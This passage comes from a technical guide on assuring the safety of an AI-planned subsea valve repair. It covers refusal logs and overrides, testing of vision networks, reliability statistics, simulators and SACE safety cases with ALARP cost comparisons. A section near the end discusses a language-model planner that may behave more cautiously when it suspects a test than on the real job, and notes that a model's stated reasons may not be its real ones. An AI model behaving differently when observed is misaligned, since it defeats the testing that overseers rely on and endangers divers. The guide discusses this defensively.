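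The last row is there because a good rule can be wrong in an emergency. Suppose a diver's umbilical is trapped, the other diver cannot free it, and the robot could cut away the obstruction but would have to come closer than 4 metres. Assume a 1% chance that the robot kills the diver and a 30% chance that the diver dies if nobody acts. Refusing would be 30 times as dangerous as helping. The supervisor therefore needs to be able to override the checker for one named action. The override should expire after a few minutes so that nobody leaves it switched on, and it should not disable the guard that stops the robot's thrusters if control is lost.

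The table has no row for refusing an order to stop, because designers should not allow a robot to refuse that order. The robot may choose how to stop safely, for instance by holding position instead of cutting power, but it should never consider whether to obey.

### Reporting a refusal

Like any alarm, a refusal has to be specific enough for the supervisor to act on within seconds. The message should name the blocked step, the condition that failed, what the robot is doing now and what would allow the step to proceed, for example "Entry blocked: pressure reading 62 minutes old. Robot parked. Take a new reading at the seal."

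If a language model writes the explanation for a refusal, the log should also keep the sensor values and the rule that triggered the refusal. A model's stated reasons may not be the real reasons for its decision, as Grover cautions about the reasoning summaries in the robot trials. Investigators will need the sensor values to determine whether the refusal was right.

The company should record every override in the same log as the refusals, along with who made it and what evidence they relied on, and review the totals after each job. If supervisors overrule the checker nine times out of ten, either its threshold is wrong or they have stopped reading the messages. The company should be just as suspicious if the log shows no refusals over months of diving.

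## Testing the machine-learned parts

The checker can vet the planner's steps reliably only if the facts it receives are correct. Suppose the operator wants a neural network to confirm, from camera images, that the robot is at the right valve before it removes the actuator in step 5. The network learns from labelled examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote, which makes it much harder to justify in a safety case.

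### Why a network is harder to justify than a switch

Anderson and Dennis estimated how often the whiskers on their pond robot would fail, but made no safety claim for its image classifier. The whole specification of a whisker switch fits in one sentence. The switch can fail in only a few ways, and its maker has records of how often each happens.

Nobody can write an equally complete specification for recognising a valve. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, argues that if engineers could state the right answer for every input, they could probably program the task without AI. Developers instead write a loose requirement, such as "find the valve", and collect thousands of labelled images, which become the real specification. If the images all show clean valves, the specification leaves out valves covered in marine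 growth, whatever the developers intended.

Ordinary testing also relies on similar inputs giving similar results, but a network's results can differ sharply between similar inputs. Someone who tests a pressure switch at 10 bar and 11 bar can safely assume that it works properly at 10.5, whereas a network may be right about two nearly identical images and wrong about one between them. Developers can't easily fix a single mistake either, because retraining may change the network's output for any other image. According to Adelard, even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result, so almost any change means testing the whole network again.

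A network can also score well for the wrong reason. Adelard gives the example of software that should find abnormalities in X-rays but learns to recognise the name of the hospital that sent most of the abnormal ones. A valve network trained on one contractor's ROV videos could similarly learn to rely on the text the contractor prints across the picture. It would then pass any test that used the same contractor's videos.

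Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently reach the reliability of conventional software. An operator may still be able to use one by showing that the system tolerates the component's mistakes, that something else catches them, or that the component removes more risk than it adds. All three arguments need evidence about how often the component is wrong and in what conditions.

### AMLAS, from requirement to robot

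The University of York's method for collecting that evidence is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out its six stages, which developers work through while they build the component. The example below applies them to the valve network, using assumed figures.

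1. **Scope.** The team starts from the hazard, which is that the robot opens a live line, and decides how much of the protection the network must provide. If a separate pressure test also identifies the valve, the network can have an easier target. The requirement describes the job and leaves out the technology: "From 3 metres away, identify the valve named in the permit."
2. **Requirements for the model.** The team turns that sentence into things it can measure. It might require the right valve in 99 of 100 approaches, in visibility down to 2 metres and with up to a centimetre of marine growth.
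3. **Data.** The team specifies what images it needs, collects them and checks them. It divides them into one set for training, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification.
4. **Learning.** The developers train the network and test it on the second set.
5. **Verification.** The team tests the finished network on the third set, which played no part in training.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the network on the robot and tests them together. A network that takes a tenth of a second on an office computer might take two seconds on the robot's.

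In the second stage, the team has to treat some errors as worse than others. Hawkins and colleagues note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than misreading it as 70. For the valve network, a "not sure" answer causes a delay of a few minutes, while a wrong answer could kill someone, so each needs its own limit. Experts then review the requirements, or the team simulates a robot that only just meets them and checks whether it operates safely.

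Most of the difficult work is probably in the third stage. The data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevant images would come from the height and angle of the robot's own camera, and complete ones would cover every visibility in the operating domain. Accuracy depends on the people who label the images. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which an eye-disease model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. As an example of poor balance, Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for detecting kidney failure that was trained on data in which 93.6% of the patients were men.

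The stages also feed back into each other. If the network fails verification in silt, the process in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) would have the team work out whether to change the robustness requirement, then gather more data. Every stage ends with a written argument that links the evidence to the claims. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked example for a car's emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from the process.

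AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given, so if the hazard study missed the danger of a vented pipe, a network could pass all six stages and still help to send a diver there. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) say in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* that AMLAS also gives limited help at the highest safety integrity levels. They propose using IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that extends functional safety standards such as IEC 61508 to AI. The technical report grades AI partly by whether the AI can make automated decisions within a safety-relevant system. The valve network would be in A1, the most demanding grade, if its answer alone let the lift begin, and in A2 if a person had to confirm the valve first.

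### How many successes are enough

Neither an argument nor a well-chosen set of images tells the operator how many tests to run. If a robot succeeds with probability R and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. To show 90% reliability at 95% confidence, the operator needs a test that a robot with only 90% reliability would pass no more than 5% of the time:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05

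For 28 trials, 0.9ⁿ is 0.052, and for 29 it is 0.047, which is below the 0.05 limit, so the robot needs 29 successes in a row. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 requires 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes 2,995 successes in a row. The number of trials needed is approximately three divided by the failure rate.

The last column below assumes that each trial is a full approach and lift lasting four hours, and that trials run around the clock.

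| Failure rate to rule out | Successes needed, with no failures | Time at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 5 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 16 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | nearly 14 years |

An operator could feasibly do the testing in the first row and perhaps the second. The testing in the first row only just meets the numerical target for SIL 1, and it does not assess how developers built the software.

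Good robots will often fail these tests. A robot with a true success rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of completing 29 trials without a failure, and one with a rate of 99% has a 75% chance. The operator can use a test that allows one failure, but that test needs 46 trials for the 90% claim and about 4,740 for the 1 in 1,000 claim.

The operator must choose the rule before starting. Suppose a developer runs the 29-trial test, sees a failure, adjusts the network slightly and tries again, for up to ten attempts in total. If the robot still succeeds in only 90% of trials after each adjustment, it has a 38% chance of passing at least once. A report that mentions only the final 29 successes would look the same as a report on a robot that passed at the first attempt. An assessor should therefore ask for the record of every test, including those on earlier versions.

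### Trials that are independent and resemble the job

A camera that takes 25 pictures a second will take 2,995 in about two minutes. If the network identifies the valve correctly in all of them, the operator has learned only that it can recognise one valve from one direction in one patch of water. The pictures are nearly identical, so they are closer to one trial than to 2,995 separate ones.

Whole trials can depend on each other too. Suppose a robot always succeeds in clear water and always fails in murky water, and the water is murky one day in five. Its true reliability is 80%. If the crew runs all 29 trials on one day, the robot has an 80% chance of passing, because it passes if the water is clear that day. If the crew spreads the trials over 29 unrelated days, the chance falls to about 0.15%. Spreading them out costs more, since the ship has to come back, but running them all on one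 day gives little evidence of the robot's reliability.

The trials must also contain the same mixture of conditions as the job. Suppose the network picks the wrong valve once in 1,000 approaches in clear water and once in 10 in silt. If 5% of the test approaches are silty, it fails about once in 170. If the robot's thrusters stir up the seabed so that half of the real approaches are silty, the same network fails about once in 20:

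0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0505

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues base their reliability model for AUVs on the operational profile, which is the mixture of conditions the vehicle meets. They define unreliability as the probability that the network misclassifies the next random input. The model calculates this by adding up the chances of meeting each input that the network gets wrong. An ordinary accuracy score estimates the same quantity, but it assumes that the test images match the operational profile, which Zhao and colleagues say is rarely the case.

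No one can test every possible image, so their method also uses evidence about robustness, meaning whether the network keeps its answer when an image changes slightly. In the image collections they cite, pictures of different things are separated by much more than the small changes robustness studies usually make. All images close enough to a test image should therefore have the same correct label. If the network gives them all that label, the test image can stand for many similar ones.

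Stable outputs from a classifier are useful only if they are correct. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels everything "dog", which is perfectly robust but useless. Their model also assumes that successive inputs are independent, but consecutive frames from an AUV's camera are not. An operator could come closer to meeting that assumption by counting each approach to a valve as one input.

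Zhao and colleagues first use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to find the hazards, then a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, to work out how reliable the network has to be. This may reduce the number of trials the network needs. Suppose the operator has to keep the risk of opening the wrong valve below 1 in 1,000. If the network is wrong less than once in 10 and an independent pressure test misses fewer than 1 wrong valve in 100, the two together meet the target. The operator can support those figures with 29 successful trials of the network and 299 of the pressure test, instead of 2,995 of the network alone, though with somewhat less than 95% confidence in the combination. The operator would also have to show that no single error, such as a wrong entry in the permit, could make both checks fail.

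### Simulated water and real water

Sixteen months of ship time is impractical for most operators, so they will want to run most trials in a simulator. Zhao and colleagues did this with a simulated AUV that surveys the seabed and inspects equipment, and they call it a first step before real-world studies. Operators can also use a simulator to test situations that would be too dangerous to create at sea, such as a thruster failure beside a diver.

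A simulation can leave out conditions found in real water, where lamps light up floating particles, colours fade with distance, and the robot's own thrusters raise silt. Adelard warns that even the most detailed models are simplified, and that nobody can predict well how small differences in the data will affect a trained network. It would be hard to have confidence in a network trained only on simulated data, so Adelard suggests using such data to fill gaps in the real data.

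Peng, Vishnu and colleagues (2024), in *Pose Estimation from Camera Images for Underwater Inspection*, trained networks to estimate a vehicle's position from its camera images, in both clear and turbid water, at sites that a vehicle had already mapped. They then used software to generate synthetic images of the scene from new positions. Adding these images to the training data made the networks significantly better in unexplored parts of the site, and combining the networks' estimates with data from other sensors made the vehicle's track smoother and more accurate. The method suits repeat visits to the same valve, but the synthetic images will not show marine growth that has appeared since the survey.

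A sheltered field test is a useful step between a simulator and the open sea. *Ariel Explores* (Singh, Dharmadhikari and Alexis, 2025) describes a test of an underwater robot with five cameras in a submarine dry dock in Trondheim, in poor visibility. The robot's exploration and inspection software came from the team's earlier work on autonomy, and the test showed that the path planning could carry over from one kind of robot to another. To cope with poor images, the robot also uses a learned prediction of its own speed. The results are encouraging for inspection, but a dock has little current and the robot did not have to lift anything.

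Running more simulations does not reduce the risk that the simulator itself is wrong. Suppose a robot completes a million simulated lifts without a failure. Its failure rate in the simulator is almost certainly below 3 in a million. But if there is a 1% chance that the simulator lacks some feature of real water that would make the robot fail one lift in 10, that possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, to the expected failure rate, and another million simulated lifts would not reduce it.

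Sea trials can reduce this doubt if the crew uses them to test the simulator as well as the robot. After each trial, engineers can repeat it in the simulator with the same current, visibility and starting position. If the robot fails at sea but succeeds in the simulator, the simulator lacks something. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to record the simulator's settings so that others can repeat the runs, and say that the simulator may need separate assurance.

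### Knowing when an estimate is poor

SAFESUB is a research project on underwater robots that work on equipment without a pilot. The idea is that a robot can back away before it does any damage if it can detect when its estimates are poor. A 3D camera provides measurements along with their uncertainty, the perception software estimates an object's position and orientation and the uncertainty in both, and the control system takes that uncertainty into account when choosing the robot's actions. These parts are still under development.

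In the seabed job, the robot might need to locate the actuator to within 3 centimetres to grip it. If it estimates the position to within 1 centimetre, it can go ahead. If silt increases the margin of error to 5 centimetres, it should wait or look from another angle.

This works only if the margin is right. Adelard cautions that the confidence values many networks produce are at best approximations and warns against treating them as probabilities. An operator can check the robot's stated margins against measured positions. If the margins should contain the true position 95% of the time, about 50 out of 1,000 true positions should fall outside them.

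A margin meant to cover 95% of positions can meet that target overall and still fail often in some conditions. Suppose 20 of 900 positions measured in clear water fall outside the margin, along with 30 of 100 measured in silt. The total is 50 out of 1,000, which is the intended 5%, but in silt the margin is wrong 30% of the time. The operator should therefore check each condition separately and keep a safeguard for conditions that nobody tested. Adelard advises against relying heavily on software to detect inputs unlike the training data.

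### Britain's nuclear sandbox

The British nuclear industry has started working through these problems with real proposals. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) describes a seven-month project in which regulators, companies and AI specialists drafted parts of safety cases for two applications. All the AI in the project learned from labelled examples and stopped learning before use.

The first application is checking welds, where a radiographer now examines X-ray images for pores and other defects that could cause a leak of radioactive material. Under the proposal, one AI component would separate defect-free images from those with defects, and another would decide which defects need action. A radiographer would review every image flagged with an actionable defect but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target is the current industry standard of detecting 90% of actionable defects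 at 95% confidence, the same claim that requires 29 successes in a row to support.

The developers trained and tested the models only on images of defects, so the tests can measure how many defects the system misses but not how often it raises a false alarm on a good weld. ONR notes that false alarms cause extra work, while missed defects create a safety risk. Good welds greatly outnumber defective ones, so even a low rate of false alarms could take up most of the radiographer's time.

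The second application, nuclear waste, includes two tasks. In one, a camera films drops of radioactive sludge and software estimates from their shape how runny the sludge is, so that an operator can decide how full to make a storage container. The preliminary target is for the software to estimate at least two of every three drops correctly. A model that was right about 80% of drops would meet that target in about 90% of sets of three if its errors were independent. But it could easily be wrong about all three, because they would be drops of the same sludge filmed under the same lamp. The companies had not yet built the training dataset, which will probably come from a rig that drops materials with known properties.

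In the other task, AI picks out particular items of waste, a job that people now do by eye. It detects about 80% of them. A separate gamma detector, which uses no AI, checks the radioactivity of the items it has picked, so the AI's choice is not final. Without this check, the detection rate would seem far too low for nuclear work, especially since the existing process has put no items in the wrong category and the companies want to keep it that way.

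The detector catches items that the AI picked wrongly, but it checks only picked items, so it does not obviously help with the 20% that the AI missed. Missing an item wastes expensive storage space if unpicked items stay with the more radioactive waste, and is dangerous if they go out with the less radioactive waste. A modest detection rate is therefore acceptable only when missed items end up somewhere safe. The equivalent rule for the valve network is that an unidentified valve stays shut and the robot leaves it alone.

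ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. Its findings are not an approval or a formal regulatory position. They rest on limited information about two applications, and a separate team would assess any real system. They also cover much simpler AI than a planner that chooses the steps of a repair.

### What ONR's commissioned research found

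ONR also commissioned research from Adelard and published it in 2026. According to ONR's summary, research has so far found no suitable way to assure the safety and security of AI whose failure would have significant consequences. It also found that AI can work in a wide range of nuclear applications if non-AI technology supports it. ONR adds that it now sees signs that a suitable architecture may make it possible to show adequate safety in some cases.

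These statements are consistent if the architecture keeps the AI's mistakes from having significant consequences. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) grades a system's risk by its effect on safety functions and by how easily other equipment or people can detect its failures. Where the effect is significant, the risk is high if failures are hard to detect and medium if they are easy to detect. If a network confidently names the wrong valve, the failure is hard to detect because the answer looks the same as a correct one. A pressure test at the valve makes this failure easy to detect, even if the network does not improve.

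Adelard recommends starting with systems that pose minimal safety risk and developing methods for limited control before attempting full autonomy. It thinks the nuclear industry is still early in the first of three phases. It expects that phase to last one or two years and the third to take three to ten, depending on demand and the speed of research.

### Supervised trials and monitoring in use

The operator can first run the network without letting it control the robot. A pilot does the job as usual while the network records which valve it would have chosen, and engineers compare the choices afterwards. This tests the network in real underwater conditions at little extra cost. The robot can then do the work with a supervisor approving each step. If the supervisor stops the robot because it is heading for the wrong valve, the operator must count that as a failure of the network, even though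 it caused no harm.

ONR describes a similar progression for waste sorting. Operators would start with strict controls, measure the AI's false alarms and misses, and relax only the controls that prove more burdensome than necessary. The company needs to plan for this from the start, because operators can't take advantage of what they learn if the system is hard to modify.

Monitoring has to continue afterwards because an unchanged network can perform worse as camera lenses wear, marine growth thickens, and the robot moves to sites with different valves. The operator should decide in advance what results would make it stop relying on the network. For example, if the network is allowed one wrong choice in 100 approaches, three or more errors in 50 approaches would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time. That would be a good reason to take away the network's authority until someone finds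 the cause.

ONR wants operators to assess the impact of each change to the system, because not every change requires complete revalidation. Moving the docking station probably doesn't affect the valve network, but a new lamp might, because it changes every image. Retraining certainly does, and the count of successes goes back to zero. For this reason, Adelard thinks AI that keeps learning during operation is unlikely to be justifiable unless any future behaviour would be tolerable.

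### Do language-model planners behave the same outside a test?

The methods above are less suited to planners built on large language models. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS is primarily concerned with more traditional machine learning, and the ONR sandbox excluded large language models. Benchmarks of physical danger measure whether a model recognises a hazard in a test, but an operator needs to know what the model will do on the job.

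The planner's behavior in a simulator and on a real robot could differ if it depends on whether the planner takes its surroundings to be real. Suppose a repair company rehearses the job in a simulator and tells the planner in its instructions that the job is simulated. If the company later connects the planner to a real robot without changing those instructions, the planner might discount evidence that its surroundings are real.

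A planner that has learned to treat odd readings as simulation faults might treat a real pressure reading the same way. A rehearsal might also send commands to a robot that someone forgot to disconnect.

Such a difference would undermine the test arithmetic, which assumes that trials resemble the job. A model that takes more risks when it believes nothing is real will look worse in rehearsals than at sea, and one that is more careful when it suspects a test will look better. In either case, 2,995 clean rehearsals would not reliably show how the planner behaves at sea.

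The company can narrow the gap by giving the planner identical instructions and data formats in both settings and never telling it that a situation is simulated. It should use physical locks and disconnected cables, rather than a sentence in the planner's instructions, to keep a rehearsal from moving real equipment. The company can also feed the planner live data from a repair that people are directing, and record its proposals without acting on them. This tests the planner under real conditions, but only one decision at a time, because once the crew departs from a proposal, nobody can see where the planner's plan would have led.

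A planner has an advantage over a vision network because other software can check its plans. Checking a proposed sequence of steps is much easier than inventing one, whereas a program that could reliably tell whether a vision network had named the right valve would make the network unnecessary. Adelard accepts that AI may be justifiable even with a high failure rate if conventional software can verify each output before anyone uses it. If 5% of the planner's proposals were unsafe and the checker missed 1 in 1,000 of those, 1 proposal in 20,000 would be unsafe and still pass the check.

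That figure holds only if the planner's errors are no harder to catch than the ones in the checker's tests. A language model may well propose something that no rule covers, such as a new way of emptying a pipe. The checker should therefore reject any type of step that is not on its list, and engineers should test it with the planner's own bad proposals as well as invented ones. If the planner runs on an outside company's model, the contract should fix the version, because an update could suddenly change the kinds of mistakes the planner makes.

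## The complete safety case for a robot-directed repair

The methods described so far give an operator an isolation plan, a rule-based checker, a guard, a supervisor and some test results. The safety case has to connect them so that someone who took no part in the work can see why divers may go near the valve. SACE, the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems, provides a template. York first issued it in July 2022 and revised it in July 2026.

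### From the top claim to the tests

The argument starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Hawkins and colleagues divide this into the claims that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe if it leaves that context. To support the first claim, developers show that they have found the hazardous scenarios, written rules that deal with each one, and built a system that follows the rules. The second claim depends on the boundary tests and minimum-risk strategies described earlier.

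At several points, the safety case also needs a separate argument for confidence in its evidence. For example, a list of 40 hazardous scenarios supports the case only if there is good reason to think the list has no serious gaps.

Hawkins and colleagues do not define "sufficiently safe". They cite a consultation in which Britain's Law Commission asked whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause accidents, or safer than the average driver. No answer won a majority. For a repair in Britain, the legal test is whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

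The safety case starts with the operating context, which covers what the software may do by itself, the operating domain, and the situations the system will meet there. Choosing the level of detail is the hard part. If an office robot's domain is described as including only "doors", the robot may drive into a glass door that its laser cannot detect. On the seabed, "diver" is also too vague if the robot's sonar can detect a diver in open water but not one crouching behind the valve.

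To find hazardous scenarios, the team takes each decision the software makes and compares the real state of the world with what the software believes. For the planner's decision in step 7, this gives four combinations:

| Line really at sea pressure? | Planner believes it is? | If it proposes entry | If it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Safe | Needless delay |
| Yes | No | Safe by luck | Needless delay |
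| No | Yes | Could kill a diver | Safe by luck |
| No | No | Could kill a diver | Safe |

A better gauge helps with the third row but not the fourth, where the planner has correct pressure information and still proposes entry. Hawkins and colleagues would describe both rows as one hazardous scenario, because incorrect information is only one possible cause of the bad decision.

Next, the team writes the safe operating concept, a set of rules for how the whole system must behave. One rule might require the parked robot to cut power to its thrusters and arm if it moves while a diver is outside the bell. The concept can also narrow the operating domain after a fault. If the sonar that tracks the divers fails, the robot might continue only with steps during which the divers stay in the bell.

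Engineers then turn these rules into requirements for sensors, software and thrusters, which can change their meaning. "The divers are clear" may become "the sonar shows no diver", which is also true when a diver is hidden behind the valve. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want a written explanation of why each detailed requirement preserves the intent of the rule it came from.

The design stage produces a log of the main decisions, a justification for each, and an independent review. For a high-risk system, the reviewer may have to come from another organisation. A design can meet every requirement and still do something dangerous that no requirement covers, so the team also studies how it could fail. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding two guidewords to the usual hazard study, "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". The second would prompt the team to consider a pressure gauge with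 a blocked port that happens to show the pressure of the sea.

Verification, the stage that changed most in the 2026 revision, has to show that the system passed its tests, that there were enough of them, and that the results are trustworthy. The team keeps a log of who did what and when, including problems and how they were fixed.

SACE omits much of what the seabed job needs. It covers one autonomous system during development, but this job combines a planner, a robot, divers and two control rooms, and the crew has to keep it safe for years. SACE also leaves conventional hazards, such as a leaking valve, to another process.

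### The argument filled in

The table below fills in the argument for the example job. Claims 2 to 9 follow the eight stages of SACE, and the last two claims cover isolation and daily use. All the entries are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The repair is sufficiently safe | Claims 2 to 11; comparison with other ways of doing the job | A practicable method that needs no diver | Pipeline operator |
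| 2. The operating context is complete | Site survey; limits on current and visibility; list of the planner's powers | A nearby automatic system that nobody listed | Pipeline operator |
| 3. The team has found the hazardous scenarios | Hazard studies; decision tables; outside review | A near miss of a kind not on the list | Leader of the hazard study |
| 4. The safe operating concept deals with every scenario | A rule for each scenario; the diving supervisor's comments | A scenario without a rule, or two rules that conflict | Diving contractor |
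| 5. The detailed requirements keep the meaning of the rules | A written link from each rule to each requirement | "Divers clear" has become "no diver on sonar" | Lead systems engineer |
| 6. The design can meet the requirements | Design log; independent review; common-cause analysis | The guard and the supervisor's screen share a sensor | Robot's maker |
| 7. The design's failures are under control | Failure analysis; tests with deliberate faults | A gauge that fails at a believable reading | Robot's maker |
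| 8. The system stays safe outside its operating domain | Boundary tests; a drill with the link and thrusters cut | The current rises faster than the margin allows | Robot's maker |
| 9. Tests show that the system meets its requirements | Test plan, log and results for this software version | An update since the tests; failed runs missing from the log | Test manager |
| 10. The line stays isolated and at sea pressure while divers are there | Valve tests; locks; fresh readings at the hold points | A wrong valve tag; a valve that leaks after the last reading | Isolation engineer |
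| 11. The crew keeps the system safe in use | Records of refusals, overrides and guard actions | Overrides increase and nobody asks why | Operations manager |

The third column is the most useful because it lists what people should look for. If it is blank for a claim, the author probably hasn't thought hard enough about that claim. The last column lists a person or company in every row because a planner cannot be held responsible for a mistake, and a claim assigned to "the project team" tends to have no owner once the team moves on.

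The second claim needs people who know the whole operation. *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure* (Twomey, 2025) treats the vessel, the shore control centre and everything else that supports remote operation as one system. One of its case studies is a fire in the control centre. In the example repair, a fire there would force the robot supervisor to leave while two divers were beside the robot, so the operating context should include such a fire.

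### How much risk remains

Assume that the planner issues an unsafe instruction in 1 job in 100. An interlock, a guard that blocks a step until its own sensors confirm the conditions, fails to stop 1 such instruction in 1,000. The supervisor misses 1 in 10 of those that get through, and half of the remainder injure a diver. The risk per job is:

0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0000005

That is 5 injuries in 10 million jobs, or 1 in 100,000 for a year of 20 jobs. The multiplication is valid only if each factor is estimated on the assumption that the earlier failures have happened. Suppose the interlock fails because its pressure sensor is faulty, and the supervisor's screen shows the reading from the same sensor. The supervisor then misses every case instead of 1 in 10, and the risk rises tenfold to 50 injuries in 10 million jobs.

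Hawkins and colleagues recommend an independent runtime monitor, which checks the system's behaviour during the job. They accept that it may use the same inputs as the parts it monitors. For a check that protects divers, the operator should insist on separate inputs as well.

The interlock's 1 in 1,000 also covers only the dangers that someone wrote into its rules. If 1 unsafe instruction in 100 is of a kind that the rules do not cover, those few instructions dominate the total:

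| Assumption | Injuries per job | Injuries per year of 20 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All protections work independently | 5 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| The supervisor relies on the interlock's faulty sensor | 5 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| The rules miss 1 unsafe instruction in 100, but the supervisor still catches 9 in 10 of these | 5.5 in a million | About 1 in 9,000 |
| As above, but the supervisor does not recognise the danger either | 5 in 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

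The last row is 100 times worse than the first, although the interlock is equally reliable in both. The operator would therefore gain more from a better hazard study than from a better interlock.

HSE has long treated a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year as the most a worker should face, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. ONR uses a stricter upper limit of 1 in 10,000 for accidents on nuclear sites. The risks in the first three rows fall between HSE's two figures, so the operator has to show that they are ALARP. The risk in the last row reaches HSE's upper limit.

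The comparison is rough because HSE's limits are for deaths, while the table shows injuries. If one injury in five were fatal, the first row would become 1 death in 500,000 years of such work. The limits also apply to one person's risk from everything at work, whereas the table covers the risk to either diver from only one type of accident. A diver also faces the ordinary dangers of diving, which may well be greater.

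The operator can check the factors behind a figure like 5 in 10 million, which is too small to confirm by waiting for accidents. On these assumptions, 20 jobs a year should produce one unsafe instruction about every five years. The chance of two in the same year is less than 2%, so two would be a good reason to stop using the planner until someone has explained them.

### Comparing the job with its alternatives

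A risk below the upper limit still has to be ALARP, so the operator must compare the job with other ways of doing it. Twomey accepts that an uncrewed ship poses no risk to a crew, but finds the wider claim that autonomy improves safety at sea unverified. The figures below are therefore also assumptions. They set the ordinary risk of diving at 2 deaths per million diver-hours in the water and count every injury caused by a planning error as a death.

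| Method | Diver-hours per job | Deaths per million jobs | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divers alone | 24 | 68 (48 from diving, 20 from handling the actuator) | £1,000,000 |
| Divers and a piloted ROV, with people planning the steps | 4 | 11 (8 from diving, 1 on deck, 2 from planning errors) | £700,000 |
| Divers and a robot, with the planner choosing the steps | 4 | 9.5 to 60 (8 from diving, 1 on deck, 0.5 to about 50 from unsafe instructions) | £650,000 |
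| A redesigned actuator with its own seal, fitted by a piloted ROV | 0 | 1 (on deck) | £200,000 |

Most of the improvement over divers alone comes from the ROV, which takes over the heavy lifting. The planner changes only who chooses the steps, and its risk ranges from slightly lower than that of the human planners to several times higher. To justify it on safety grounds, the operator would need evidence that it makes fewer serious errors than people do or that it shortens the dive. The £50,000 saving is not enough, because HSE is wary of "reverse ALARP" arguments, in which a company uses a saving to justify more risk than an established method carries.

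The company would find it much harder to justify rejecting the redesign, because it may do so only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. That test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The judge weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and required the employer to prove the disproportion.

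No fixed ratio defines when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. At the Sizewell B nuclear inquiry in the 1980s, HSE suggested that it might be worth spending up to three times the benefit on a measure to protect workers, and up to ten times the benefit on a measure against high risks to the public.

This example assumes that the redesign costs £5 million to develop and would serve 400 jobs over 20 years. Compared with the planner's best figure, it would prevent 8.5 deaths per million jobs, or 0.0034 deaths over the 400 jobs. At £2 million for each death prevented, roughly the value British government departments use, that benefit is worth £6,800. Even ten times that is only £68,000, so £5 million looks grossly disproportionate.

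However, the company must also count what the redesign saves. A job without divers costs £450,000 less because it needs a smaller ship and no saturation system, so 20 such jobs a year save £9 million. These savings would cover the development cost in under seven months. After that, the safer method is also cheaper, so its cost cannot be disproportionate. The high cost of diving is probably one reason the company wanted a robot, and it is also a reason to remove the divers altogether.

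The operator could reply that the new actuator may take three years to develop while the valve is broken now, which could justify the proposed job for a limited period. The operator could also reply that some valves may need divers to convert them first. If a conversion takes 10 diver-hours and the ordinary repair takes 4, the conversion adds 6 hours of exposure now and saves 4 at each later repair, so it reduces total exposure only if the valve will need at least two later repairs. Neither reply applies to a new pipeline, because the designer can specify the diverless unit from the start.

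### What people found when they wrote such cases

There are few real examples to copy. *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (King and Nair, 2025) describes applying SACE to a large experimental submarine for the defence sector. King and Nair struggled to find evidence that anyone had used the method on a real system, particularly in defence, and had to work out much of the implementation themselves.

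The most detailed account is *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024), which contains a partial safety case for a glovebox with two robot arms. A glovebox is a sealed container in which nuclear workers handle radioactive samples through built-in gloves. The hardware existed, but the AI that would identify, cut, clean and pack the samples was hypothetical. Two of the paper's authors also wrote SACE, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

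The researchers soon had too many scenarios. Even in a closed box with controlled lighting and pressure, there were so many possible activities that they narrowed the study to four: moving to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample and classifying an object. By publication, they had finished two of the eight stages and estimated that the project was about 40% complete, because most of the effort comes early. A seabed site is far less controlled, so its operator should expect more scenarios and will probably have to limit what the planner may do.

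Mulvana and colleagues expect the case for the autonomous functions to roughly double the time spent on safety, at least at first. They found no guidance in SACE for checking that the analysis was complete, and relied on peer review. This is a serious gap because the hazard list matters more than any other evidence in the example job. A second team could make its own list without seeing the first. If each list contains important hazards that the other lacks, both teams have more work to do.

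They conclude that nobody can apply SACE after choosing the hardware, because the early stages are meant to shape the design. Yet their own project had fixed hardware from the start, and they doubt that many nuclear projects design their hardware from scratch. A repair company that adds a planner to an ROV it already owns would be in the same position. It could still do the analysis, but should do it before buying the software, because the ROV might lack a sensor or an independent cut-off that the case needs.

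Their most useful finding for the seabed job is that ordinary automation could replace many of the autonomous decisions. Steps 1 to 10 nearly always come in the same order, so a fixed sequence with hold points could direct most repairs, and engineers could check all of it. The planner would be useful mainly when something unexpected happens, such as a seized valve. But its proposals are least likely to resemble anything in its tests in those cases, so the company might do better to call a person.

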